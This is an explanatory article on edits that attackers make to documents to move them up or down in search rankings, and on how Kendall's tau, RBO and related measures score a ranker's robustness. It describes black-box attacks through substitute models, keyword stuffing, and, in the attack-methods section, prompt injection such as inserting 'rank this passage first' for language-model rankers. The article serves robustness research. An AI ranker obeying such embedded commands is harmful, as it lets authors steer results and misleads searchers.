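# Document manipulation attacks on ranking models, and how rank correlation is used to score robustness

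## How editing a document changes its place in a ranking

A ranking model, or ranker, is any program that orders documents by how well they answer a query. Search engines use rankers to order web pages, shops to order products, and question-answering systems to choose the few passages a language model receives before it writes an answer. In each case, the people who write the documents can also rewrite them. A document manipulation attack is an edit intended to change a document's place in the ranking. Researchers call a ranker robust when such edits have little effect on its output, but their definitions of "effect" vary.

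### A first search and a reranker

Comparing a query closely with millions of documents takes too long, so most systems work in two stages. A fast first search fetches a limited set of candidates. A slower and more accurate model, the reranker, then puts them in their final order. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) gave every reranker the top 100 documents from the first search; other studies use as many as a thousand.

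Suppose someone types "remove red wine stain" and the first search returns five short documents. The last column gives the grade a human assessor might assign, from 0 (useless) to 3 (a full answer).

| | Text | Query words in it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | To remove a red wine stain, blot the cloth, then cover the mark with salt. | 4 | 3 |
| B | Red wine on the carpet? Soda water lifts it within minutes. | 2 | 2 |
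| C | Our spray can remove any stain. Order a bottle today. | 2 | 1 |
| D | How wineries remove tannin from red wine before bottling. | 3 | 0 |
| E | Wood stain in red, walnut and black. | 2 | 0 |

A search that only counted matching words would put D second, although page D is about winemaking and doesn't help clean a tablecloth. A good reranker would return A, B, C, D, E. This is the clean list, the order before any edits. Now the company that sells the spray adds the line "How to remove a red wine stain" at the top of page C. If the addition works, the order becomes C, A, B, D, E, which is the attacked list. Page C is the target document, the one the attacker edits to change its rank.

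The first search limits what such an edit can do. A page that reads "Spilled merlot on the rug? Try club soda" shares no word with the query, so a word-matching search never retrieves it and the reranker cannot promote it. *Robust Information Retrieval*, a tutorial by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), therefore separates attacks that bring a document into the candidate list from attacks that raise it within the list. Its example of the second kind is a document that climbs from place 97 to place 3.

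### The kinds of ranker

BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, still does the first search in many systems. It adds up a contribution from every query word *t* that the document *d* contains:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{f_t+k_1\,(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar{\ell})},\qquad w_t=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

The rarity weight *w<sub>t</sub>* makes rare words count for more, as Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) explain in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*. Here *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word. The fraction that multiplies this weight increases with *f<sub>t</sub>*, the number of times the word occurs in the document. It also corrects for length by dividing the document's length ℓ by the average length in the collection (ℓ with a bar). Engineers choose the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b*.

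Repeating a query word raises a document's score, but each repetition adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, with *k*<sub>1</sub> at 1.2, a word that occurs once contributes 1.00 times its rarity weight, a word that occurs twice contributes 1.38 times, and a word that occurs five times contributes 1.77 times. However often the word occurs, the multiple stays below 2.2. Keyword stuffing, the crudest form of manipulation, exploits this part of the formula. The tutorial by Liu and colleagues shows a hotel page that repeats "best resort" and "Washington" to match the query "What's the best resort in Washington?"

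From the late 1980s researchers also trained rankers on examples. These models use features, which are numbers that engineers compute for each document, such as its BM25 score, how close together the query words appear, how many other pages link to it, and how often users click on it. RankSVM computes a weighted sum of the features, using weights trained to put as few pairs of documents as possible in the wrong order. LambdaMART instead adds up the outputs of many decision trees. An ensemble of LambdaMART rankers won one track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking challenge (Burges, 2010, *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*). When such a model uses links and clicks, someone who can only edit a document's text can influence only part of its score.

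Neural rankers process the text itself and can connect "merlot" with "red wine". The best-known family is based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) joined the query and one passage into a single input of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model to output the probability that the passage is relevant. They scored each candidate passage separately and sorted the passages by score. Edits to text beyond the token limit therefore don't affect the score. A related model, monoT5, generates the word "true" or "false" and uses the probability of "true" as its score. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, models like these are still the standard in commercial search because they are cheap to run.

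Large language models can rank documents from a plain instruction, without training for the task. Engineers prompt them to do this in four ways. The prompts here are shortened or adapted from ones that *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) and Ebrahimi and colleagues reproduce.

| What the model receives | The question | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One document (pointwise) | Does the passage answer the query? | 100 |
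| Two documents (pairwise) | Which passage is more relevant? | 4,950 for all pairs, fewer with a sorting method |
| Several documents (setwise) | Which of these is the most relevant? | Fewer than pairwise sorting |
| A list (listwise) | Rank these passages by relevance | 9, in windows of 20 |

*SPD* (2026) concludes that, among methods that need no training, pairwise prompting gives the best rankings but requires the most computation, while setwise prompting offers the best compromise between ranking quality and computation. Listwise rankers usually process a long list in overlapping windows. A window of 20 documents that advances 10 places at a time covers 100 candidates in nine calls.

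### Scoring each document alone or reading them together

For measuring an attack, the most important difference among these rankers is whether a document's score can depend on the text of other documents. BM25, RankSVM, LambdaMART in its usual form, the BERT-type models above and pointwise language models score each document alone. BM25 does use averages over the whole collection, but one edit hardly shifts them. When the spray company edits page C, only C's score changes. C may move to any position, but A stays ahead of B, and B stays ahead of D and E.

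With a listwise ranker, an edit to C can change the order of A and B even if neither was edited, because the model reads all five documents in one prompt and ranks them together. This design is meant to let the model compare candidates, whereas pointwise methods cannot use other candidates as context (*Re$^3$Rank*, 2026). It also lets an attacker disturb the ranking of other people's documents.

Pairwise ranking falls in between. Suppose the model compares every pair of documents and ranks them by number of wins. On the clean list, A has four wins and B has three. If the edited C now beats A but still loses to B, A drops to three wins and ties with B, even though the model's direct comparison of A and B hasn't changed.

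The terms "pairwise" and "listwise" can mislead here because, in the older literature on trained rankers, they describe how a model learns, as Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval*. RankSVM, for example, learns from pairs but scores each document alone once trained. Separate scores can also mislead, because some language-model systems return a score for each document but put twenty documents in one prompt to save time. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* that in such systems a document's score depends on which others share its prompt and on the order of the documents. Scoring one document per prompt removes both influences.

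A ranker that reads candidates together can change its output without any attack, for example when the input order changes. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, rate sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise and high for listwise. If an experiment compares a listwise ranker's output before and after an attack, the difference includes some of this instability as well as the effect of the edit, unless the researchers hold the input order fixed or measure the instability separately.

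### Who edits, and with what access

Users give most of their attention to the first few results, and clicks fall steeply further down, so page authors who care about a commercially valuable query watch its ranking and revise their pages in response. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) describes this as competitive search and notes that page authors tend to imitate the top-ranked page. Language models can now automate these revisions.

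Much of this activity is legitimate. Search engine optimisation includes "white-hat" work, which improves a page within the search engine's rules, and "black-hat" work, which exploits weaknesses in the ranker. If the spray company had added real instructions for wine stains, page C would have deserved a higher rank. The two kinds of work are hard to tell apart from the text alone.

Most attackers want to promote their own document. Some experiments also test demotion, in which an edit pushes a relevant document down; outside the laboratory this requires some way to write on another author's page, such as a comment or a review. An attacker may care about one query or about a whole group of queries on the same topic. For one query, the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, writes the attacker's problem as

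$$\max_{p}\;\bigl(K-\pi_f(q,\,d\oplus p)+\lambda\cdot \mathrm{Sim}(d,\,d\oplus p)\bigr)$$

Here *p* is the edit, *d* ⊕ *p* is the edited document, and π<sub>f</sub> is its place in the list that ranker *f* produces. The top of the list is its first *K* places. The second term rewards similarity to the original text, and λ sets its weight. The larger λ is, the more the attacker must keep the document readable and close to its original meaning rather than stuff it with keywords.

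The method of attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which words most influence the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, so they usually send the ranker many queries, label the documents it puts near the top as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and train a substitute model on those labels. They then develop edits against the substitute and try them on the real ranker. This can work almost as well as having full access. In figures from the 2024 tutorial, one word-substitution attack succeeded in 94.4% of cases with full access and in 91.4% through a substitute.

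Some attacks swap a few words for synonyms, others rewrite phrases or whole sentences, and others insert new text, often at the beginning of the document, where many neural rankers are most sensitive to changes. If the ranker is a language model, the inserted text can be a command such as "rank this passage first", which the model may follow instead of treating it as content. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't work on BM25, which counts the words in a command as it would those in any other text.

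### Lost relevance and changed order

The standard measure of ranking quality is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It starts from human grades. Each document earns a gain that grows with its grade, and a discount shrinks that gain the lower the document stands:

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{\,grade_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ possible\ order}}$$

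The result ranges from 0 to 1. On a standard set of web queries from 2019, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured 0.497 for BM25 alone, 0.732 after reranking with a small BERT-type model, and 0.748 after reranking with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that graded passages from 0 to 3.

Applied to the five documents about wine stains, with the grades unchanged by the edits, the formula gives these values:

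| Order | What happened | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | Clean list | 1.000 |
| C A B D E | C rose two places | 0.736 |
| A B E C D | E rose two places | 0.993 |
| A B C E D | E rose one place | 1.000 |

C and E each gained two places, so by that measure the two attacks were equally successful. The first hurt the searcher considerably, because an advertisement displaced the best answer. The second did almost no harm, and swapping two useless documents did not change nDCG@10. Likewise, if A and B had equal grades, an edit that put B first would leave nDCG@10 at 1.000, although A's author would lose the most valuable place on the page. An edit can even raise nDCG@10 if it lifts a good document that the ranker had placed too low.

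Loss of relevance harms the person who searches. A change of order can harm the authors whose pages moved, or the operator who wants a ranking that outsiders cannot steer, even when the searcher notices nothing. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls a ranker robust if a relevance measure such as nDCG changes by no more than a chosen amount δ when edited documents enter the collection. Under that definition, the swap of A and B is not a failure. Other studies directly compare the rankings before and after the edit, for instance with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of documents whose relative order changed, regardless of their relevance.

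Even without an attacker, a relevance score can miss large changes in which documents a scorer selects. Frohmann and colleagues shuffled the input order for five language-model scorers whose nDCG@10 differed by at most 0.010. The sets of documents that each scorer kept above a fixed cutoff overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 from one shuffle to the next, depending on the scorer. A system that passes those documents to a reader or another model would have passed on different material each time.

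Even nDCG@10 is not always computed the same way. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the grade itself as the gain, rather than 2<sup>grade</sup> − 1. With their version, the attack by page C lowers the score to 0.817 instead of 0.736, for the same documents in the same order. Lin and colleagues also warn that scores from different test collections cannot meaningfully be compared, because queries and documents differ in difficulty.

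A robustness score summarizes in one number how ranked lists differ before and after an attack. It has to measure how much a particular outcome (the target's place, the order of the list, or the quality of the top results) changes for a specified level of attacker access, set of edits, and number of edited documents.

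## Kendall's tau and other ways to measure how far a list has moved

In the wine-stain example, the spray company's edit changed the order from A, B, C, D, E to C, A, B, D, E. The usual way to measure such a change is to compare the documents two at a time. Five documents form ten pairs. A and B are in the same order in both lists, so they are a concordant pair. A and C switched order, as did B and C, so these are discordant pairs. The other seven pairs kept their order, which makes eight concordant pairs and two discordant ones.

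### One name for two scales

The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced his coefficient, tau (τ), in 1938. It subtracts the number of discordant pairs, *n<sub>d</sub>*, from the number of concordant pairs, *n<sub>c</sub>*, and divides by the number of all pairs. The Kendall distance (KT) is the share of pairs that are discordant. For a list of *n* documents:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2},\qquad \mathrm{KT}=\frac{n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

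The spray company's edit gives τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 and KT = 2/10 = 0.2. If no documents are tied, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so *n<sub>c</sub>* is the total number of pairs minus *n<sub>d</sub>*. It follows that τ = 1 − 2·KT, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. An unchanged list has τ = 1 and KT = 0, and a reversed list has τ = −1 and KT = 1.

*A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) explains τ in terms of two documents picked at random. τ is the chance that they kept their order minus the chance that they flipped, and KT is the chance that they flipped. If the two orders are unrelated, both chances are one half and τ is 0 on average. The number of discordant pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one list into the other.

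Researchers use the name "Kendall's tau" for both scales and for a third. Yilmaz and colleagues mean the coefficient. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, report "Kendall's-τ distance", meaning the share of discordant pairs, and explain the difference in a footnote. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, use the name for the raw count of discordant pairs, which runs from 0 to 45 for ten documents. The difference matters because the coefficient rises as two lists become more alike, while the distance and the count fall. A score of 0.2 means that one pair in five flipped if it is a distance, but two in five if it is a coefficient. A negative value can only be the coefficient, and a value above 1 can only be the count. For values from 0 to 1, the reader has to find out what score an unchanged list would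 get.

### Top change and rank-biased overlap

Kendall's tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top. To compare rankings before and after authors revised their pages, Goren and colleagues therefore added two measures that depend on the top of the list.

Top change (TC) is 1 if the document in first place differs between the two lists and 0 otherwise. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts KT and TC for neural rankers and averages each over all test queries. An average TC of 0.3 means that the first result changed for 30% of the queries.

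Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*. It compares sets of documents at every depth of the list. At depth *d*, take the first *d* documents of each list and work out the share *a<sub>d</sub>* that the two sets have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,a_d$$

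The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Goren and colleagues chose 0.7, so depth 1 receives 30% of the weight, depth 2 receives 21%, depth 3 about 15%, and the first ten depths together 97%. RBO is a similarity measure, so a higher value means a smaller change in the ranking.

Take ten documents, A to J, and three changes to their order. For RBO, assume that the lists agree completely from depth 10 onwards.

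| Change | Discordant pairs (of 45) | KT | τ | TC | RBO (*p* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J moves from last to first | 9 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.49 |
| A and B swap (first and second) | 1 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.70 |
| I and J swap (ninth and tenth) | 1 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.998 |

Moving J to the top takes it past nine documents, which makes nine discordant pairs. For RBO, the agreement at depth 1 is 0 because the attacked list starts with J and the clean list starts with A. At depth 2, the sets {J, A} and {A, B} share one of two documents. At depth 3 they share two of three, and so on until depth 10, where both sets hold all ten documents. The weighted average of these agreements is 0.49.

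The two swaps have the same KT and τ values, even though a searcher would notice one at once and probably never see the other. Their TC and RBO values do differ. But TC is 1 both for J's leap and for the exchange of A and B, although J may be a useless page and B was already second best.

An RBO score means little without its *p*, because the choice of *p* changes the score considerably. With *p* at 0.9, J's leap gives an RBO of 0.77 instead of 0.49.

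### Allowing for the size of the edit

None of these measures takes account of how much the attacker had to change. If a document climbs nine places after its author has replaced the entire text, the ranker may be doing its job. If it climbs nine places because of one added comma, something is wrong. Goren and colleagues therefore proposed versions of KT in which a discordant pair counts for less when the two documents changed more:

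$$\mathrm{KT}_{\delta}=\sum_{\text{discordant }(i,j)}\frac{1}{1+\delta(i,j)}$$

They worked with rankers that represent a document as a vector of features, such as its BM25 score. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the change in document *i*'s vector, there are three ways to fill in δ:

| Version | δ(*i*, *j*) | Two documents with identical changes of length 1 | Two documents with opposite changes of length 1 |
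|---|---|---|---|
| KT-sum | ‖*v<sub>i</sub>*‖ + ‖*v<sub>j</sub>*‖ | 2 | 2 |
| KT-diff | the gap between ‖*v<sub>i</sub>*‖ and ‖*v<sub>j</sub>*‖ | 0 | 0 |
| KT-rel | ‖*v<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>j</sub>*‖ | 0 | 2 |

KT-sum adds the sizes of the two edits. KT-diff compares only their sizes, so a swap can count in full even when both authors rewrote everything. KT-rel also considers whether the edits went in the same direction. TC-sum, TC-diff and TC-rel apply the same discounts when the top-ranked document changes, treating the old and new top documents as the pair.

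The three versions give the same result when only one document has changed. Suppose the only edit is J's, and it has length 3. Each of the nine discordant pairs then counts 1/4, for a total of 2.25. If an edit of length 0.5 had produced the same climb, the total would be 6, indicating a less robust ranker.

Goren and colleagues leave out a standard step in the weighted Kendall distance, which is dividing by the total weight of all pairs. They point out that in a list of two documents, dividing would cancel the discount, and a swap would score 1 however large the edit. Without this division, the scores have no fixed maximum, since a longer list has more pairs to add up. The scores also depend on which features the engineers chose and how they scaled them. A BERT-type ranker reads the text itself and has no such feature list, so applying the discount there requires choosing a way to measure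 the distance between two texts.

### One edited document can barely move τ

Most attacks edit a single document. If the ranker scores each document alone, the others keep their order among themselves, and only pairs that include the target document can be discordant. If the target moves *m* places, up or down, it passes *m* documents and creates exactly *m* discordant pairs:

$$\mathrm{KT}=\frac{m}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

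The longest possible move, from one end of the list to the other, has *m* = *n* − 1 and gives KT = 2/*n*. Moving one document therefore can't raise the Kendall distance above 2/*n* or lower τ below 1 − 4/*n*. For ten documents, these limits are 0.20 and 0.60, and J's move reaches both. A document that goes from last place to first leaves τ at 0.96 in a list of 100 and at 0.996 in a list of 1,000.

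Yilmaz and colleagues report that researchers often treat two rankings with a τ of 0.9 or more as "effectively equivalent". This convention comes mostly from comparing two ways of ranking search systems by quality. It is unsuitable for judging attacks because, in any list of 40 or more documents, every attack on a single document would count as harmless, even one that moves the worst page to the top.

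τ also adds nothing to the rank boost, the number of places the target document rose, because under these conditions one can be computed from the other with *m* = (1 − τ)·*n*(*n* − 1)/4. τ carries slightly less information, since a fall of 20 places gives the same value as a rise of 20. It also depends on the length of the list. C's rise of two places among the five wine-stain pages gave τ = 0.60, the same as J's rise of nine places in a list of ten. A climb from place 97 to place 3 gives τ = 0.962 among 100 candidates and 0.9996 among 1,000. The target document's old and new places together determine the whole attacked list, so a study that reports both has given all the data needed to compute τ, TC or RBO.

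The formula is still useful for checking reported results. If a study edits one document in a list of 100, uses a ranker that scores each document independently, and reports an average τ of 0.7, that value is impossible under the setup described. More documents must have changed, the lists must have come from different sets of candidates, or the study must be using "Kendall's tau" for a different measure.

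The ceiling rises when attackers edit more documents. If they edit *k* of the *n*, the remaining *n* − *k* still keep their order, and so

$$\mathrm{KT}\le 1-\frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In a list of 100, five edited documents can bring τ down to 0.80, ten can bring it to 0.62, and fifty can bring it to −0.51. If every document is edited, τ can fall all the way to −1. This was possible in the student writing competition from which Goren and colleagues took their data, where five or six authors competed for each query and could all revise their pages between rounds. In that setting, τ captures changes that no single document's rank boost would. It also makes sense when an attacker wants to scramble the whole list and uses a low rank correlation as the objective.

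### Removing the target document

The ceiling doesn't hold for a listwise reranker, where an edit to one document can reorder the others. Suppose J's author adds a sentence, and the ranker returns J, A, C, B, D, F, E, G, H, I. J has passed nine documents as before, but B and C have also swapped, and so have E and F. Now 11 of the 45 pairs are discordant, so KT is 0.24 and τ is 0.51.

This τ mixes two effects, J's promotion and the disturbance among documents that nobody edited. They are easy to separate. Delete the target document from both lists and compute τ on the rest:

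$$\tau_{-t}=1-\frac{2\,n_d'}{(n-1)(n-2)/2}$$

where *n<sub>d</sub>*′ counts only the discordant pairs that don't include the target. In the example, two pairs of 36 are discordant, which gives 0.89. For a ranker that scores each document alone, the value is exactly 1, whatever the attacker does to the target. Anything below 1 comes from the ranker reading documents together, or from randomness in its output.

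That second possibility needs its own control, and the natural one is to rank the clean documents twice under the same conditions as the attack run and compute the same τ between the two lists. If that τ is 0.90, a τ of 0.89 after the attack is hardly evidence of collateral damage.

With a listwise ranker, the rank boost can also understate what happened to the target. If one document from above drops below the target and another from below rises above it, the target keeps its rank and its rank boost is zero, although its order relative to two documents has changed. Here the full τ does add information, if the study reports it with the rank boost and τ<sub>−t</sub>. The edit-discounted measures give sensible results here too, because two unedited documents that swap have δ = 0, so the swap counts in full.

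### Tied documents

So far every list has been a strict order, but rankers often produce ties. If a language model grades 100 passages on a scale from 0 to 3, at least 1,200 of the 4,950 pairs have equal grades, and more if the grades are unevenly spread.

When documents tie, τ can depend on how the software orders them, even if the ranker is unchanged. In the wine-stain example, the pairwise ranker's clean list had no ties, but after the edit A, B and C have three wins each. If the software keeps tied documents in their old order, the attacked list is the same as the clean list and τ is 1. If it returns C, B, A, three pairs are discordant and τ is 0.40.

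Kendall's own solutions leave the ties in place. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The version called tau-a still divides by all pairs and gives 7/10 = 0.70, which is also the average over all ways of breaking the tie. The version called tau-b corrects for the number of ties:

$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

*N* is the number of all pairs, and *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of tied pairs in the two lists. In this example, tau-b is 7/√(10·7) = 0.84. Vigna (2014) shows in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* that tau-b has the same form as the cosine similarity of two vectors with one coordinate for each pair of documents. Tau-b can reach 1 only if the same pairs are tied in both lists.

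The rule τ = 1 − 2·KT no longer holds when there are ties. The example has no discordant pairs, so KT is 0, but tau-b is 0.84 rather than 1. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) describes a version of the distance that adds a fixed penalty between 0 and 1 for each pair that is tied in one list but not in the other. A penalty of one half gives KT = 0.15 in the example, which matches tau-a under the rule. Penalties of one half or more keep the distance a metric, which means, among other things, that the distance between two lists is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. With a penalty of zero, two different lists can have a distance of zero.

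Researchers have not settled how to handle ties in practice. Goren and colleagues assume that the ranker always breaks ties in the same way, for instance by document number, and compare the resulting orders. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, object to this approach for RBO. A fixed rule inflates the similarity because it puts tied documents in the same order in both lists, and a random rule adds noise. In one of their examples, the RBO between two six-item lists ranges from 0.34 to 0.71 depending on how the ties are broken. The right choice for an attack study probably depends on what it measures. If it measures changes in the order searchers see, the fixed rule is part of the system under test. If it measures how clearly the model's scores separate one page from another, the ties should be left unbroken.

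### Lists that end at place ten

Many systems return only the first ten results, so the lists before and after an attack may contain different documents. Suppose the clean top ten is A to J, and an attacker lifts page X from place 60 to place 1. The top ten then becomes X followed by A to I, and J drops out.

Plain τ is undefined here because it needs the same documents in both lists. If we compute it only on the documents that appear in both, A to I, τ is 1 because their order is unchanged, so the score doesn't reflect the attack. The share of documents in common does fall, to nine in ten, but this measure ignores order. It would be ten in ten for a top ten turned upside down, as Fagin and colleagues note.

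They extend the Kendall distance instead, by working out what a cut-off list implies. A document in the top ten must stand above every document outside it. The rules for a pair are as follows:

- If both documents appear in both lists, the pair counts 1 if the order differs and 0 if it doesn't.
- If one list has both and the other has only one of them, the one that appears there must rank higher in that list, so the order is known on both sides and the pair counts 1 or 0 as usual.
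- If each list has a different one of the two, the order must have flipped, and the pair counts 1.
- If one list has both and the other has neither, nobody can tell. The pair counts as a penalty that the researcher chooses, from 0 (assume the best) to 1, with one half as the neutral choice.

In the example, X now ranks above A to I, all of which used to rank above it, so nine pairs have flipped. The pair X and J has also flipped, which brings the distance to 10. Dividing by the 55 pairs that the eleven documents form gives 0.18.

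One justification for the neutral penalty is that it equals the average distance over all the ways the two lists could continue. But the extended measure is not a metric. Fagin and colleagues give the example of the top-two lists (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The distance from (1, 2) to (1, 3) is 1 and the distance from (1, 3) to (3, 4) is 2, but the distance from (1, 2) directly to (3, 4) is at least 4. Adding up the distances over several rounds of edits can therefore understate how far the list has moved in total.

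Webber and colleagues designed RBO for lists of this kind. It needs no rules for missing pairs, but it does need an assumption about the unseen part of the list. Corsi and Urbano illustrate this with two lists cut off after six items, at *p* = 0.8. Depending on which items follow, the true RBO lies between 0.619 and 0.747. The usual estimate, which assumes that the agreement at the last visible depth continues, is 0.703. Software that stops adding after the sixth item gives 0.485, which is below the lowest possible value. Similarly, stopping the sum at depth 10 with *p* = 0.7 would give J's leap 0.46 instead of 0.49, and two identical lists 0.97 instead of 1.

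The problem usually doesn't affect rerankers, because they order a fixed set of candidates and researchers can compare the full lists. It still arises when a study saves only the top ten, or when the attack adds a new document to the candidate list.

### Giving more weight to the top

RBO is one answer to the complaint that τ treats all places alike, and another is to keep comparing pairs but weight them differently. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight search systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Both have τ = 0.64, although only the second ranks the best systems correctly. The same problem can occur in real data. In an evaluation of search systems from the TREC conference series, a scoring method that takes less work than the full method agreed with it at τ = 0.73 overall, but at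 −0.38 among the ten best systems and 0.96 among the ten worst.

Their alternative, AP correlation, checks each document only against those above it. For the document at place *i* of the attacked list, count how many of the *i* − 1 documents above it also stood above it in the clean list, and call this *c<sub>i</sub>*. Then

$$\tau_{ap}=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{c_i}{i-1}-1$$

An error near the top weighs more because it is averaged over fewer documents. If errors are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation equals τ on average. Unlike τ, AP correlation is not symmetric. J's move gives 0.37 with the clean list as the reference and 0.78 with the attacked list, so researchers have to report which they used.

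Vigna's weighted τ gives each pair a weight of 1/*r* + 1/*s*, where *r* and *s* are the places of the two documents, and averages the results from using the places in one list and in the other. It also handles ties. For lists without ties the measures compare as follows:

| Change | τ | AP correlation | Vigna's weighted τ | RBO (*p* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second swap, 10 documents | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
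| Ninth and tenth swap, 10 documents | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Last to first, 10 documents | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Last to first, 100 documents | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

Weighting the pairs gives the two swaps different scores, but in a list of 100 the largest possible promotion, from last place to first, still leaves AP correlation at 0.90, because most pairs don't involve the promoted document. The RBO for such a promotion hardly changes with the length of the list.

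Vigna's main evidence comes from scoring the four million pages of English Wikipedia by their links. Counting incoming links and PageRank, Google's original measure of importance, put nearly the same pages at the top, but τ between them was only 0.75. Most of the disagreement was among obscure pages with one or two links, whose order is largely noise. Conversely, two measures based on the length of link paths had a τ of 0.92, although one put "United States" first and the other "Kharqan Rural District". Vigna's weights raised the first value to 0.95 and lowered the second to 0.28. Similarly, a reranker that shuffles the irrelevant candidates at the bottom of its list could have a lower τ although no searcher would notice a difference.

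But the results depend heavily on the choice of weights. In Vigna's experiments, weights that shrink more slowly with rank gave almost the same values as plain τ. Weights that shrink with the square of the rank gave a correlation of 1.00 between links and PageRank, and also erased the differences between the other sensible measures.

Much of the case for τ is that, without ties, it has no settings, so two research groups with the same lists must get the same number. It also has a fixed zero. If an attack replaced the clean order with a random one, τ would average 0 for a list of any length. RBO at *p* = 0.7 would average 0.32 for ten documents and 0.03 for a hundred, because short lists overlap by chance. J's leap has an RBO of 0.49 in the list of ten and 0.48 in the list of a hundred, but only the second value is far above chance. A complete reversal of ten documents still has an RBO of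 0.11. Vigna makes the related point that RBO is not a correlation, since its definition doesn't treat a reversed list as the worst case.

The equal weights can also be an advantage. A system that passes its top 20 passages to a language model may depend on the order around place 20 as much as at the top. An author whose page drops from place 12 to place 30 is also worse off, but the drop barely changes RBO at *p* = 0.7.

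None of τ, TC and RBO measures whether the documents that moved were relevant. In the wine-stain list, τ is 0.60 both for the edit that put an advertisement first and for the one that lifted the useless page E to third place. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* extends the Kendall distance with weights for relevance and position, so that moving a highly relevant document adds more to the distance. The relevance weights require human grades for the documents, and a study that has those grades can report the loss in nDCG@10 directly.

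## What can be proved about a ranker's resistance to edits

A proof of robustness covers every edit up to a stated size, including edits nobody has thought of, while an experiment covers only the edits someone tried. For rankers that add up weighted features, such proofs take a few lines of algebra. Neural rankers are too complicated for that, so researchers prove robustness for a modified ranker that averages its scores over many randomly altered copies of each document.

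### The smallest edit that matters

Goren and colleagues write *d* for a document's feature vector and *v* for the change that an edit makes to it. A linear ranker such as RankSVM computes the score *f*(*d*) = *w*·*d* + *b*, where *w* is the vector of weights and *b* is a constant. The length of a vector, written ‖*v*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

They define pointwise robustness as the length of the smallest edit that raises a document's score:

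$$\rho_{point}=\min\|v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(d+v)>f(d)$$

For every linear ranker, the largest edit guaranteed to leave a document's score unchanged is practically zero. Even a tiny change to any feature with a non-zero weight raises the score if it is in the right direction. LambdaMART can do better because its decision trees depend only on whether features lie above or below certain thresholds, so a change that crosses no threshold leaves the score the same. But a higher score changes the ranking only if it moves the document past another one.

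Pairwise robustness takes the rival into account. If *d*<sub>1</sub> ranks above *d*<sub>2</sub>, it is the length of the smallest edit to *d*<sub>2</sub> that reverses their order:

$$\rho_{pair}=\min\|v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(d_2+v)>f(d_1)$$

Goren and colleagues prove that, for a linear ranker, this edit need be no longer than the distance between the two feature vectors, plus a hair. The author can simply copy the rival's features and add a little. For some pairs nothing shorter works, but most need less. An edit of a given length raises the score most when it points in the same direction as *w*, and it then gains ‖*w*‖·‖*v*‖ points. The edit therefore has to be longer than

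$$\frac{f(d_1)-f(d_2)}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose a ranker has two features with weights 3 and 4, so that ‖*w*‖ = 5. A page that trails its rival by 0.5 points needs an edit longer than 0.1 to overtake it, and one that trails by 3.6 points needs an edit longer than 0.72.

### Stability and the size of the weights

To compare how different rankers react to the same edit, Goren and colleagues use another property, stability. A ranker is stable at level *K* if an edit never changes a score by more than *K* times its length. For a linear ranker,

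$$|f(d+v)-f(d)|\le\|w\|\cdot\|v\|$$

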